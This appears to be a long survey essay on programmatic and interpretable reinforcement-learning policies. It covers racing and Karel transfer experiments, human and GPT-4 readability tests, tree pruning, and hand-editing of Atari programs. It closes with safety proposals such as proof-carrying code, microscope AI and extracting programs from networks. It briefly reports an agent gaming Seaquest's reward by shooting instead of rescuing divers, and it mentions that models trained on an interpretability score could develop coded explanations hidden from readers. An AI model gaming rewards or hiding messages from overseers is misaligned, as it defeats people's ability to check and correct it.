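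Five of the program's eight wins came after training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2. Most of the networks trained on those two tracks couldn't complete a lap even there, so their crashes elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer. The two wins after training on Aalborg have a milder version of this problem, because ten of the 25 networks had failed on Aalborg. If those ten also failed on the new track, three more crashes were enough for the result to be recorded as "crash".

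PROPEL's programs also started from the hand-set controller, which was slow but never crashed. The results for the PROPEL trees, too, suggest that slower drivers cope better. The trees were faster than the PROPEL programs on all five training tracks, but finished on only five of the 20 pairs, compared with ten for the programs and two for the networks. Trees and PID programs are both programmatic policies, so the difference in how often they finished might be due to speed but can't be due to being a program.

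### Larger grids

Trivedi and colleagues tested policies in the Karel grid world, where speed isn't a factor. They trained the policies on grids of 8 or 12 squares a side and then ran them on grids of 100 squares a side. The table compares programs found by LEAPS with VIPER's trees and with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. All three use the same local perceptions.

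| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, large grid | Recurrent network, large grid | VIPER, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Harvest | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The stairs and maze results are striking, but the network had scored only 0.13 on the small stairs, so it had little skill to transfer. On the four corners, the network and the tree kept their scores, as LEAPS did.

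Trivedi and colleagues also report scores of almost zero for a network that sees the whole grid. Its input changes size with the grid, so they had to retrain it from scratch at the larger size. That tests learning rather than transfer. A fully convolutional network is a better comparison because it applies the same small filters everywhere and so accepts a grid of any size. It scored 1.00 on the small stairs and 0.97 in the small maze, but −0.20 and 0.01 on the large versions.

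The two tasks on which LEAPS's performance fell show that a program can overfit too. In the topping-off task, the robot walks along the bottom row and adds a marker wherever it finds one. The small grid has three such places on average, and the program that LEAPS found repeats its routine three times. A loop that ran until the end of the row would have worked on any grid. For harvesting, LEAPS produced a list of actions without any loops, which is useless on a grid with far more squares. The stairs program transferred because it climbs until it reaches the goal.

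Another test kept the grid small but trained each method on only some of the possible marker positions. With 5% of the positions for topping off, or about 26 of 512, LEAPS scored 0.67 on the full set and the best of the other methods scored 0.28. With 5% of the positions for harvesting, LEAPS scored 0.01 and VIPER 0.44. The harvesting figures are hard to interpret because 5% of the possible positions is still more than three billion, probably far more than training sampled.

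### A more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs had coped with new tracks because they were slow. A network that has learned to drive a track as fast as possible may reach a sharper bend at a speed that no steering can correct. To test this, they trained new networks with a reward that puts less value on speed:

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Setting β to 1 gives the original reward, and the cautious version uses 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V(β − |d|). If d is 0 on the centre line and 1 at the edge, as TrackPos is, the original reward increases with speed anywhere on the track. The cautious reward increases with speed only in the middle half of the track and decreases with speed outside it. Training with it therefore encourages the network to slow down whenever the car might drift wide.

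The table shows average lap times. The last column gives the share of cautious networks that finished on each new track, counting only those that had learned to complete their training track.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 76% |
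| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | 100% |

The cautious networks were slower on the training tracks but could usually drive the new ones. Those trained on Aalborg were still faster than the program on all three of the harder tracks. So the original networks didn't crash simply because they were networks.

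These percentages come from small groups. Only 13 of the 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 learned to complete a lap there, and only 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. The 100% figures therefore describe four networks. If the true success rate were 50%, all four would still succeed about one time in 16. An engineer could discard the networks that failed on the training track, but would have to train several to get one that worked.

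More than the reward may have changed, because the figures for the original network come from the three 2018 models rather than from new networks trained with the same settings and a β of 1. Rajabpour and colleagues also did not repeat the blocked-sensor test. Slow driving seems a less likely explanation for that test's result, because the network never got further than 71 metres and so had little chance to build up speed.

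They conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also fail on new tracks if the search could find faster programs. Nobody has tested this directly by training a program that matches the original network's lap times. The PROPEL trees come closest to such a test, and their poorer transfer fits the conjecture.

### A network with fewer inputs

In Karel, local perceptions alone are not enough for a robot to climb stairs, because it can perceive exactly the same things going up as going down. Trivedi and colleagues dealt with this by using a recurrent network, which is harder to train. Rajabpour and colleagues instead used a plain network and added the robot's last action to its inputs.

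This network scored 1.00 on the stairs, maze, four corners and topping-off tasks on both the small and large grids. On harvesting, it scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one. Averaged over 30 seeds, it matched or beat LEAPS on all five tasks at both sizes.

The inputs largely explain this. The robot has four yes-or-no perceptions and five possible last actions, which makes 16 × 5 = 80 combinations, and none of them depends on the size of the grid. A robot following the wall of a large maze meets the same 80 situations as in a small one, so the large maze is hardly unfamiliar to the network. A network that takes the whole grid as input, however, receives an input in a large maze unlike any it was trained on. Because the robot's network has only 80 possible inputs, an engineer could print its complete behaviour as a table.

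Better training may account for some of the improvement. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings and kept the best. For three of the tasks, they also trained from every possible placement of the robot and its goal. The scores for LEAPS and the recurrent network are the ones published in 2021, so those methods didn't get the same tuning. LEAPS is also no longer the strongest program search, since hill climbing over Karel programs has matched or outperformed it.

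### Separating the program from its circumstances

The earlier race track experiments compared a program that drove slowly with a network that drove fast. The Karel experiments compared a program that had loops and only a few inputs with a network that was hard to train. Each comparison changed several things at once, so none could show that using a program instead of a network caused the difference in results. Slower driving accounts for much of the difference on the race tracks, and the small set of inputs accounts for much of it in Karel.

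These are arguably benefits of using a program. Nobody specified which two of the 29 sensors the accelerator should use. The sketch and the preference for short programs led the search to a sparse controller, and the limits of the language kept the car slow. By contrast, the people who chose the cautious reward already knew that the networks crashed on harder tracks. A restricted language may therefore protect somewhat against conditions that its designers didn't foresee.

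The reply is persuasive when the restriction happens to suit the new conditions, but it makes the benefit less mysterious and easier to obtain in other ways. An engineer who only wants a driver that copes with new tracks could penalise speed and keep the network. People also chose the programs' restrictions when they wrote the PID sketch and decided that a Karel robot should perceive only the neighbouring squares.

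### Parking in a tighter space

The state machines of Inala and colleagues seemed a better case for programs, because a car leaving a tight parking space has to repeat a manoeuvre. The gap between the two parked cars is 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test, so the car has to move back and forth more times in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, and tried each from 100 starting positions.

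| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

The state machines lost 10 percentage points in the tighter space and the networks lost 68. The networks still solved slightly more of the test positions, because they had learned the original task much better. But two of the state machines never failed in the test, so state machines would be the better choice for someone who could check many candidates and keep the best. Neither method would be much use to someone who had to deploy the result of the first training run.

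Both kinds of learner seem to fail because their search misses policies that they could represent. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could in principle carry out the same manoeuvre as a state machine. Even a decision tree could do it if its inputs included the car's last action, since "keep reversing until the car behind is close" would then need no other memory.

### A maze that needs a queue

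Rajabpour and colleagues still think that programs have an advantage and that the usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal it. They propose tasks that require data structures such as stacks and queues. Recurrent networks can in theory perform any computation, but in practice they struggle to learn to use these structures.

Their example is a maze with few walls. In an ordinary Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it and can escape by following the wall on its right, which requires no memory of where it has been. The sparse maze has corridors two squares wide, where this method fails, so the robot has to remember which squares it has visited.

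They gave the task to FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and trained it on grids of 20 squares a side. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. The program puts the starting square in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the square at the front, adds its unseen open neighbours to the back, and stores the route to each one. Squares one step from the start leave the queue before squares two steps away, so the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one. The method works on grids of any size, and the program scored 1.00 both on the original grids and on grids of 100 squares a side. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the original size and 0.11 on the larger one.

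The FunSearch result comes from a single run, while the network's comes from 30 seeds. The algorithm is standard in introductory textbooks, so the language model almost certainly knew it already. The network never learned the small maze, so we can't tell from its score on the large one whether a competent network would have generalised.

The program and the network also had different information. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a robot that senses only the squares around it, but their instructions to the language model explain how to read the position of every wall and of the goal, so the program has a map. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" between states. Successive squares in the queue may be far apart, which isn't a problem for a program working on a map, but a robot without one would have to walk between them. In the Karel experiments, by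 contrast, the program saw only the neighbouring squares, and the network that saw the whole grid did badly on larger grids. A fairer test would give both the same local readings and leave the program to build its own map as it explored.

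## Can people read and correct the resulting programs?

Early papers mostly assumed that programmatic policies were readable, and Verma and colleagues (2018) did not test theirs with readers. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) wrote that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the interpretability of such policies. They added that calling a policy a program does not show that it is interpretable, because a neural network is also a program, written in a language for stacking layers and units.

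### Predicting, understanding and repairing

People read controllers for different reasons, so a program can suit one reader and be little use to others. An operator beside a machine wants to predict what it will do next. An inspector deciding whether to approve the controller wants to understand the whole program. An engineer who has seen the controller go wrong wants to find and change the lines responsible.

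A small example comes from Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They print a controller for MountainCar, the task in which a weak car rocks its way up a hill. If x is the car's position and v its velocity, the controller computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

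don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, and moving right at 0.01. The scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the controller pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the controller pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can predict the next action this way, but the overall strategy is harder to see from the nine constants. Near the valley floor, the controller pushes whichever way the car is already going, except that it pushes right when the car is drifting left slowly.

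Large trees have the same problem. If the 9,757-node tree for the half-cheetah were balanced, computing one action would take about 13 comparisons, but a person reading the whole tree would have to read 4,878. Kohler and colleagues borrow the distinction between the effort of computing one answer and that of reading the entire model from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.

### Tests with human readers

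Few researchers have tested programmatic policies on people, partly because such studies are slow and expensive. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an early study in which 15 participants received a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network for the cart-pole task. They traced each one by hand to predict its action in given states and rated how easy it was to use, while the researchers timed them. A study with so few people and such a simple task can detect only large differences.

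*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a much larger study, in which 231 participants recruited online predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or a description in ordinary text. Compared with text, trees raised the study's prediction score by 2.5 points and programs raised it by 1.4. The standard error was about 0.56 for both, so the benefit of programs over text could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 points.

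Text led to worse predictions on average, but participants with little experience of computer science predicted better from text than from trees (by 2.2 points) or programs (by 1.4 points). A tree that helps an engineer may therefore hinder the operator who works beside the machine. Participants also preferred to use text despite its worse average result, so asking people which format they like is a poor substitute for testing what they understand.

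### Measuring readability by computer

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures of interpretability that need no human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for a person's effort to predict it, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort to read the whole program.

The measures work only if every policy is written in the same way. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that their trees took 236 microseconds per action when run by a standard software library and 79 when rewritten as plain Python. The logic was the same, so the difference came from the software. In the 2025 study they therefore "unfold" each policy into Python that performs one simple operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type took almost the same time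 even when one had many more parameters than another.

Researchers distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and measured the speed and size of a selection. Trees chose actions faster than networks because each choice uses only one path through the tree. However, a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best across all tasks. A small network gave the best balance of return and simplicity on LunarLander, while a tree did so on Pong. On Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers, none of the small policies reached the score that counted as solving the game.

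Kohler and colleagues argue that the measures are sound because they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But the measures agree only with that broad pattern, and nobody read the 40,000 policies. Unlike a person, a processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.01 about as easily as it compares two numbers. Changing "ball height" to "s[7]" throughout a program would make it shorter without affecting its speed, but a person would find it harder to read. The size measure also needs more work for programs with loops, because their unfolded length can change from one step to the next.

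### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for readers. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, without going through it line by line. Another copy, which sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, tries to write the program again. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, because otherwise the first could simply dictate the code. The score for a set of n programs is

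LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

where π is the original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. GPT-4 makes five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

The first test used ten standard C programming tasks, such as sorting a list. GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary program correctly but failed on all ten deliberately unreadable versions, which were winning entries in a contest for obscure code.

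The second test used programs for MicroRTS, the strategy game described earlier. Bashir and colleagues made some versions harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a search | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

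The scores fall as the clutter increases, as a measure of readability should. But a different program picked at random from the same 20 also matched the original's actions 73% of the time, because much of the game is routine work such as gathering resources. Twenty-three useless lines were therefore enough to make GPT-4's explanation no more helpful, on this measure, than picking a program at random.

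A score can also be high despite a misunderstanding. One original program gave top priority to training workers. The rebuilt version gave this task lower priority but behaved identically, because the player cannot afford anything else at the start of the game. The two programs might play differently in a game with more starting resources.

Bashir and colleagues say that studies with people should remain the gold standard. GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program, and less about an unusual programming language than the engineer who designed it. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training on the score, because the explanations could turn into coded instructions that only the other model can follow. This warning counts against the suggestion made for AlphaEvolve that a language model's grade for simplicity could guide a search.

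### Pruning a tree

Hu and colleagues limited the depth of ProRL's programs from the start. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* instead starts with a large tree copied from a network and removes branches as long as the return stays high.

Its main method runs the tree and counts how often each node is used. It then removes a batch of the least-used nodes and checks whether the smaller tree's return meets a minimum. If it doesn't, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes needed to meet the minimum. It also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't affect behaviour. The software records the return after each accepted cut, so an engineer can see how each one affected performance.

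The minimum return for the next tree is

min(max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R is the return of the current tree, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return ever allowed, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, with Δ set to 10 and Φ to 160, so that Γ is 190. If the current tree scores 185, the next must score at least 175. If it scores 165, the next must score at least 160, so a series of small losses can't add up to a large one. If the current tree happens to score 210, the next needs only 190, so one lucky result doesn't block further pruning. These figures are invented.

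The table shows some of the steps for a version of LunarLander in which the engines can fire at any strength. A return of 200 counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves is small enough to print on a page. It has 3% of the original tree's leaves, keeps 87% of its return and still solves the task. It also did much better than the tree with 116 leaves, so smaller trees don't always perform worse. However, returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 91 to 164, and some of the differences between trees are probably due to chance. An engineer who picked the 32-leaf tree because it scored best among the small ones should retest it on new runs.

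This method did better in most environments than two simpler methods, which cut the tree either at a fixed depth or wherever one action dominated. On the cart-pole, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

Pruning branches by how often they are visited risks deleting a rarely used branch that prevents a crash, as the paper acknowledges. The check on return is meant to protect such branches, but it can do so only if the emergency occurs during the test runs. If a branch is needed once in 10,000 landings and the check uses 100, the method will probably delete it. The paper measures readability by counting leaves and defers studies with people to future work.

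### Editing a policy by hand

INTERPRETER, the method in Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper, produces decision trees that people can edit. It trains the trees to imitate a neural network, using either DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, and writes the best tree as a Python program made of if-statements. The weighting made little difference in tests.

INTERPRETER's main change from VIPER is that a single node can test the difference between two readings, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. The drawback is the number of possible pairs. In this version, Seaquest has 172 readings, which give 14,706 differences. INTERPRETER first removes readings that never change, leaving 54 readings and 1,431 differences.

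The 64-node programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees that tested only single readings fell far short of the networks on those games. INTERPRETER also matched the network on the half-cheetah robot, which suggests that the trees reported earlier for that robot were huge partly because they tested one reading at a time. It failed on two other robots, Walker2D and Hopper.

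Kohler and colleagues then corrected some programs themselves. Their program for Pong has six tests, and one part of it reads:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
    else: return "RIGHT"
```

In Pong, the joystick command "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. The program tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works in the normal game because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated, but it stops working if the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did badly against an opponent that stood still. An earlier project had dealt with the same fault by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

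In Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for shooting enemies. Both the network and the program copied from it learned to shoot and seldom brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

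The two repairs are different kinds of evidence. The Pong repair required someone to find and change a faulty test inside the program, which nobody could do with a network's weights. The Seaquest repair added a line that acts before the rest of the policy runs, so it could have worked on a network too. It didn't require anyone to understand the rest of the program, which would have been difficult. One test, for example, subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. Because the new line comes first, it also overrides everything below it, including any rule for avoiding sharks.

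An earlier paper that shares two authors with INTERPRETER had already described both faults, so the team knew where to look. It is less clear whether someone reading a program for the first time would notice an unreported fault. In simplified Pong, a solver rather than a reader found the fault.

The INTERPRETER user study also leaves open whether people can read and correct the programs. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods from 0 to 10 on how well they could follow, trust and adjust them. INTERPRETER scored highest, but participants didn't have to predict any actions, make any edits or, according to the questionnaire, read the policies carefully. One of the rival policies was a set of polynomials with dozens of terms. The ratings therefore reflect first impressions from people who already knew how to read code.

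A program can reproduce an expert's decisions exactly and still mislead readers about the rule behind them. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, which was to apply 27 units after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. The program chose the same amounts every time, but it did so using tests such as whether nitrogen minus biomass was below −930.64. An agricultural expert confirmed that the readings it relied on most made sense. Even so, a reader given only the program would have trouble recovering the schedule, and the program's choices could differ from the schedule on a farm where crops grew at a different pace.

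### When a network supplies the inputs

People can read and correct a program only if its inputs have a clear meaning. INTERPRETER's Atari programs use quantities such as `Ball.y`, which come from OCAtari, software that reads the positions of objects directly from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory, so it needs another way to find the objects in the image, usually another neural network.

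In object-centric methods, a network turns the image into a list of objects with their positions, and a readable program acts on the list. Concept-bottleneck methods go further and require every decision to use only a small set of named concepts, such as the distance between the paddle and the ball. SCoBots, a system by Delfosse and colleagues, uses such concepts to train a network for Atari games and then converts the network into rules. According to Kohler and colleagues, it was the first method to produce interpretable policies for these games consistently, but it needs a language model to define the concepts and human experts to narrow them down.

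The choice of concepts limits what the program can do. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. If the list of objects leaves out the oxygen gauge, no program built from that list can use the oxygen level. Some object finders treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although the player needs to know where they are to get through the maze. A reader could see that the Seaquest program doesn't use the oxygen level, but only if they thought to check.

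The network that finds the objects also remains a black box. If it mistakes a reflection for the ball, the program will move the paddle to the wrong place, even though every line of code looks correct. Separating the network from the program does make such errors easier to locate, because an engineer can compare the ball's reported position with its true position in a few thousand images. A network that goes straight from images to actions has no intermediate output to check in this way.

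That advantage disappears if the inputs have no names. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compress each set of Atari screens into 16 numbers, which a network chooses for itself, and then fit a decision tree to them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the networks they copied. One path through a tree works like this:

- feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right
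- feature 7 is 0, which is below 1.97, so go left
- feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so take action 7

A reader can follow these steps but can't tell from them whether the player is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Qian and colleagues also calculate how much each feature contributes to each decision, but this doesn't show what the features represent. An engineer couldn't make the kind of repair that worked in Pong, because no line of the program refers to the opponent.

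Qian and colleagues tested the Ms. Pac-Man tree on 50 people, who worked out its action in four game states and then rated how much they trusted it, from 1 to 5. This tests whether an operator can predict the next action. A participant could get all four right by comparing numbers, without knowing why the tree acts as it does, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that people understood the policy or could correct it. Qian and colleagues list giving each feature a meaning as future work. They acknowledge that LunarLander doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are already physical quantities such as speed and angle.

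## Could this approach make more capable AI systems transparent?

The controllers described so far do small jobs, such as balancing a pole, driving a simulated car or playing an old video game. Some writers on AI safety want to apply the same idea to far more capable systems. A powerful learned model would discover the knowledge or algorithm, and people would rely only on a result that they or proof-checking software could inspect.

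### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version. Powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification. AI would discover the algorithm and write both the code and the proof. People would control the specification, and the hardware would not run any program whose proof failed. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One proof checker the paper cites is 300 lines of Python.

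They replace the network after training because its smooth response to small changes in its weights helps only while it learns. Ordinary software can then run just as efficiently on the same hardware, and they expect no loss of performance from the replacement.

Code also divides into functions, each of which can have its own proof. If each extra symbol doubles the number of possible proofs, a search for one 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two searches for 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total.

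Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, or a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first network's weights. The second approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. They worry that a model may need human-level general intelligence before it can put all its knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late for safety.

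They call their plan the only path to controllable AI of that kind. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. Every safe system therefore has a proof, but people may not be able to find it. Checking every state the machine can reach would count as a proof, but could take too long to be practical. As with small controllers, the proof also depends on the specification and the model of the world behind it.

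### Expert systems written by untrusted models

A forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, makes a less formal proposal, in which a network would write a readable chess program instead of choosing the moves. A move chosen by the network is hard to check, because judging it takes skill at chess. But anyone who trusted the program could trust its moves without trusting the network, just as a reader who checks a mathematical proof can trust it without trusting the mathematician.

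The post's main example is medical advice. Developers can't test a language model on every possible question, so they can't be very sure that it will never recommend homeopathy. They could instead have the model write an expert system, a program that reasons from explicit rules. They could then verify that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy.

It could be very easy to check that the program never recommends homeopathy. If the program chooses from a fixed list of treatments that doesn't include homeopathy, it can't recommend it. Checking that the program recommends the right treatment for each patient is much harder, and requires medical evidence as well as readable code.

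### Learning from a model without deploying it

In a third proposal, microscope AI, people learn from the model and then make the decisions themselves. Hubinger (2020) describes it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers first train a model to predict some set of data, using interpretability tools to verify that it isn't optimising, meaning searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, so that people can make better decisions.

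It is unclear whether anyone can separate prediction from optimisation. As Hubinger points out, a model that can identify the best action for an agent probably has to run some kind of search. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes also applies, because an unfaithful explanation would teach people something false. However, they could test what they had learned before acting on it.

The other doubt is whether human understanding is enough to compete with AI systems that act. It may be enough for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but it would be too expensive for many small decisions and useless for fine motor control. Hubinger notes that people might use that understanding to build other systems for such tasks.

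### How MIPS turns a network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the extraction route on very small networks. Tegmark is one of the authors, and the paper presents the work as a modest first step towards the proposal he made with Omohundro. The method, MIPS, starts from a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a memory, called the hidden state, from each step to the next:

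hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state (a vector of numbers) and yᵢ is the output. The functions f and g are small neural networks. MIPS has to find readable formulas for both.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does. The network's memory, called the hidden state, can take many equivalent numerical forms, just as the same map can be drawn with north pointing in any direction. Random starting weights usually lead to an awkward form. MIPS converts the hidden state to one in which its components interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

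The next step treats the network as a finite state machine, whose memory can take only a limited number of values. A network's hidden state can in principle take any value, but when Michaud and colleagues plotted hidden states for simple tasks, the points fell into tight clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with whole numbers or bits (zeros and ones).

For whole numbers, MIPS uses what the paper calls an integer autoencoder. In one dimension, suppose the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS replaces the four decimals with these four integers. For bits, it tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits, which need four clusters, to about 21 trillion for four bits, which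 need 16.

Once the states have labels, f and g become lookup tables. The last step, symbolic regression, searches for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. MIPS puts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the list.

For adding two binary numbers, the extracted program keeps an output bit and a carry bit. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits, the rules are

next output = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0

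next carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 and 1, the program reads the binary digits from the right, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first pair gives an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The second pair plus the carry also gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third pair plus the carry gives 1, with nothing left to carry. The output from right to left is 0, 0, 1, so the sum is 100, which is 4 in binary. The network had learned the method that schoolchildren use. Michaud and colleagues then proved, with some manual work in a verification language, that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

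### Which tasks it solved

The benchmark had 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 numbers. Michaud and colleagues also gave these tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, with three attempts at each. To solve a task, either method had to produce a program with perfect accuracy.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo didn't |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS didn't | 11 | 19 |

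MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Only MIPS could add binary numbers or extract the law of motion for an object under gravity, but it could not track the largest number so far, which GPT-4 Turbo could.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now mainly of historical interest, and it was never like for like. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo saw ten input values and the ten matching outputs, while the recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't show that MIPS outperforms language models, only that it can solve some tasks that a language model can't. The better measure of extraction is how often MIPS produced a correct program from a network that had learned its task perfectly, which was about half the time.

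MIPS failed on the remaining tasks mainly for two reasons. Some networks had noisy states, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Others didn't behave like finite state machines. For example, to find the most common number in a list, the networks used continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot label.

### From small networks to language models

Later work has moved to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids the labelling problem by designing a transformer whose computation is discrete from the start, so symbolic regression can be applied directly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers of an ordinary design into programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. One operation selects the earlier positions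 in a text that matter to the current one, another averages the information from those positions, and a third applies a function at each position.

The translation is exact if a rescaling step in the transformer can be treated as linear. But the resulting program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Huang and colleagues delete everything that has little effect on the output. Where possible, they also replace tables of numbers with named operations such as "the position before this one". They accept the shorter program if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the transformer agree on every prediction for it.

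This often produced short programs for tasks that MIPS had failed on, such as copying a text, matching brackets and finding the most common symbol. It worked only for transformers that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the others rely on more tangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, apply program extraction to real language models with up to three billion weights, but only to one component. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which decides how much every word should draw on the others. Hayes and colleagues show a language model examples of a head's behaviour and ask it for a Python function that predicts this pattern from the text alone. They score the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights  as

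Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If a head puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two words and the program predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The best available programs averaged 0.69 in GPT-2 and 0.79 in the largest model, Llama-3B.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But some of those heads were doing very little. In one model, TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better than switching them off. In the other two models, programs did better than switching heads off at every fraction tested.

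The programs are also not very specific to individual heads. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for a different head, so the match may reflect a general pattern, such as attending mostly to the first word. Even a perfect set of these programs would leave most of the model's computation in neural form, because each program describes only which words a head attends to, not how the head uses the information from them.

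### Whether code is transparent because it is code

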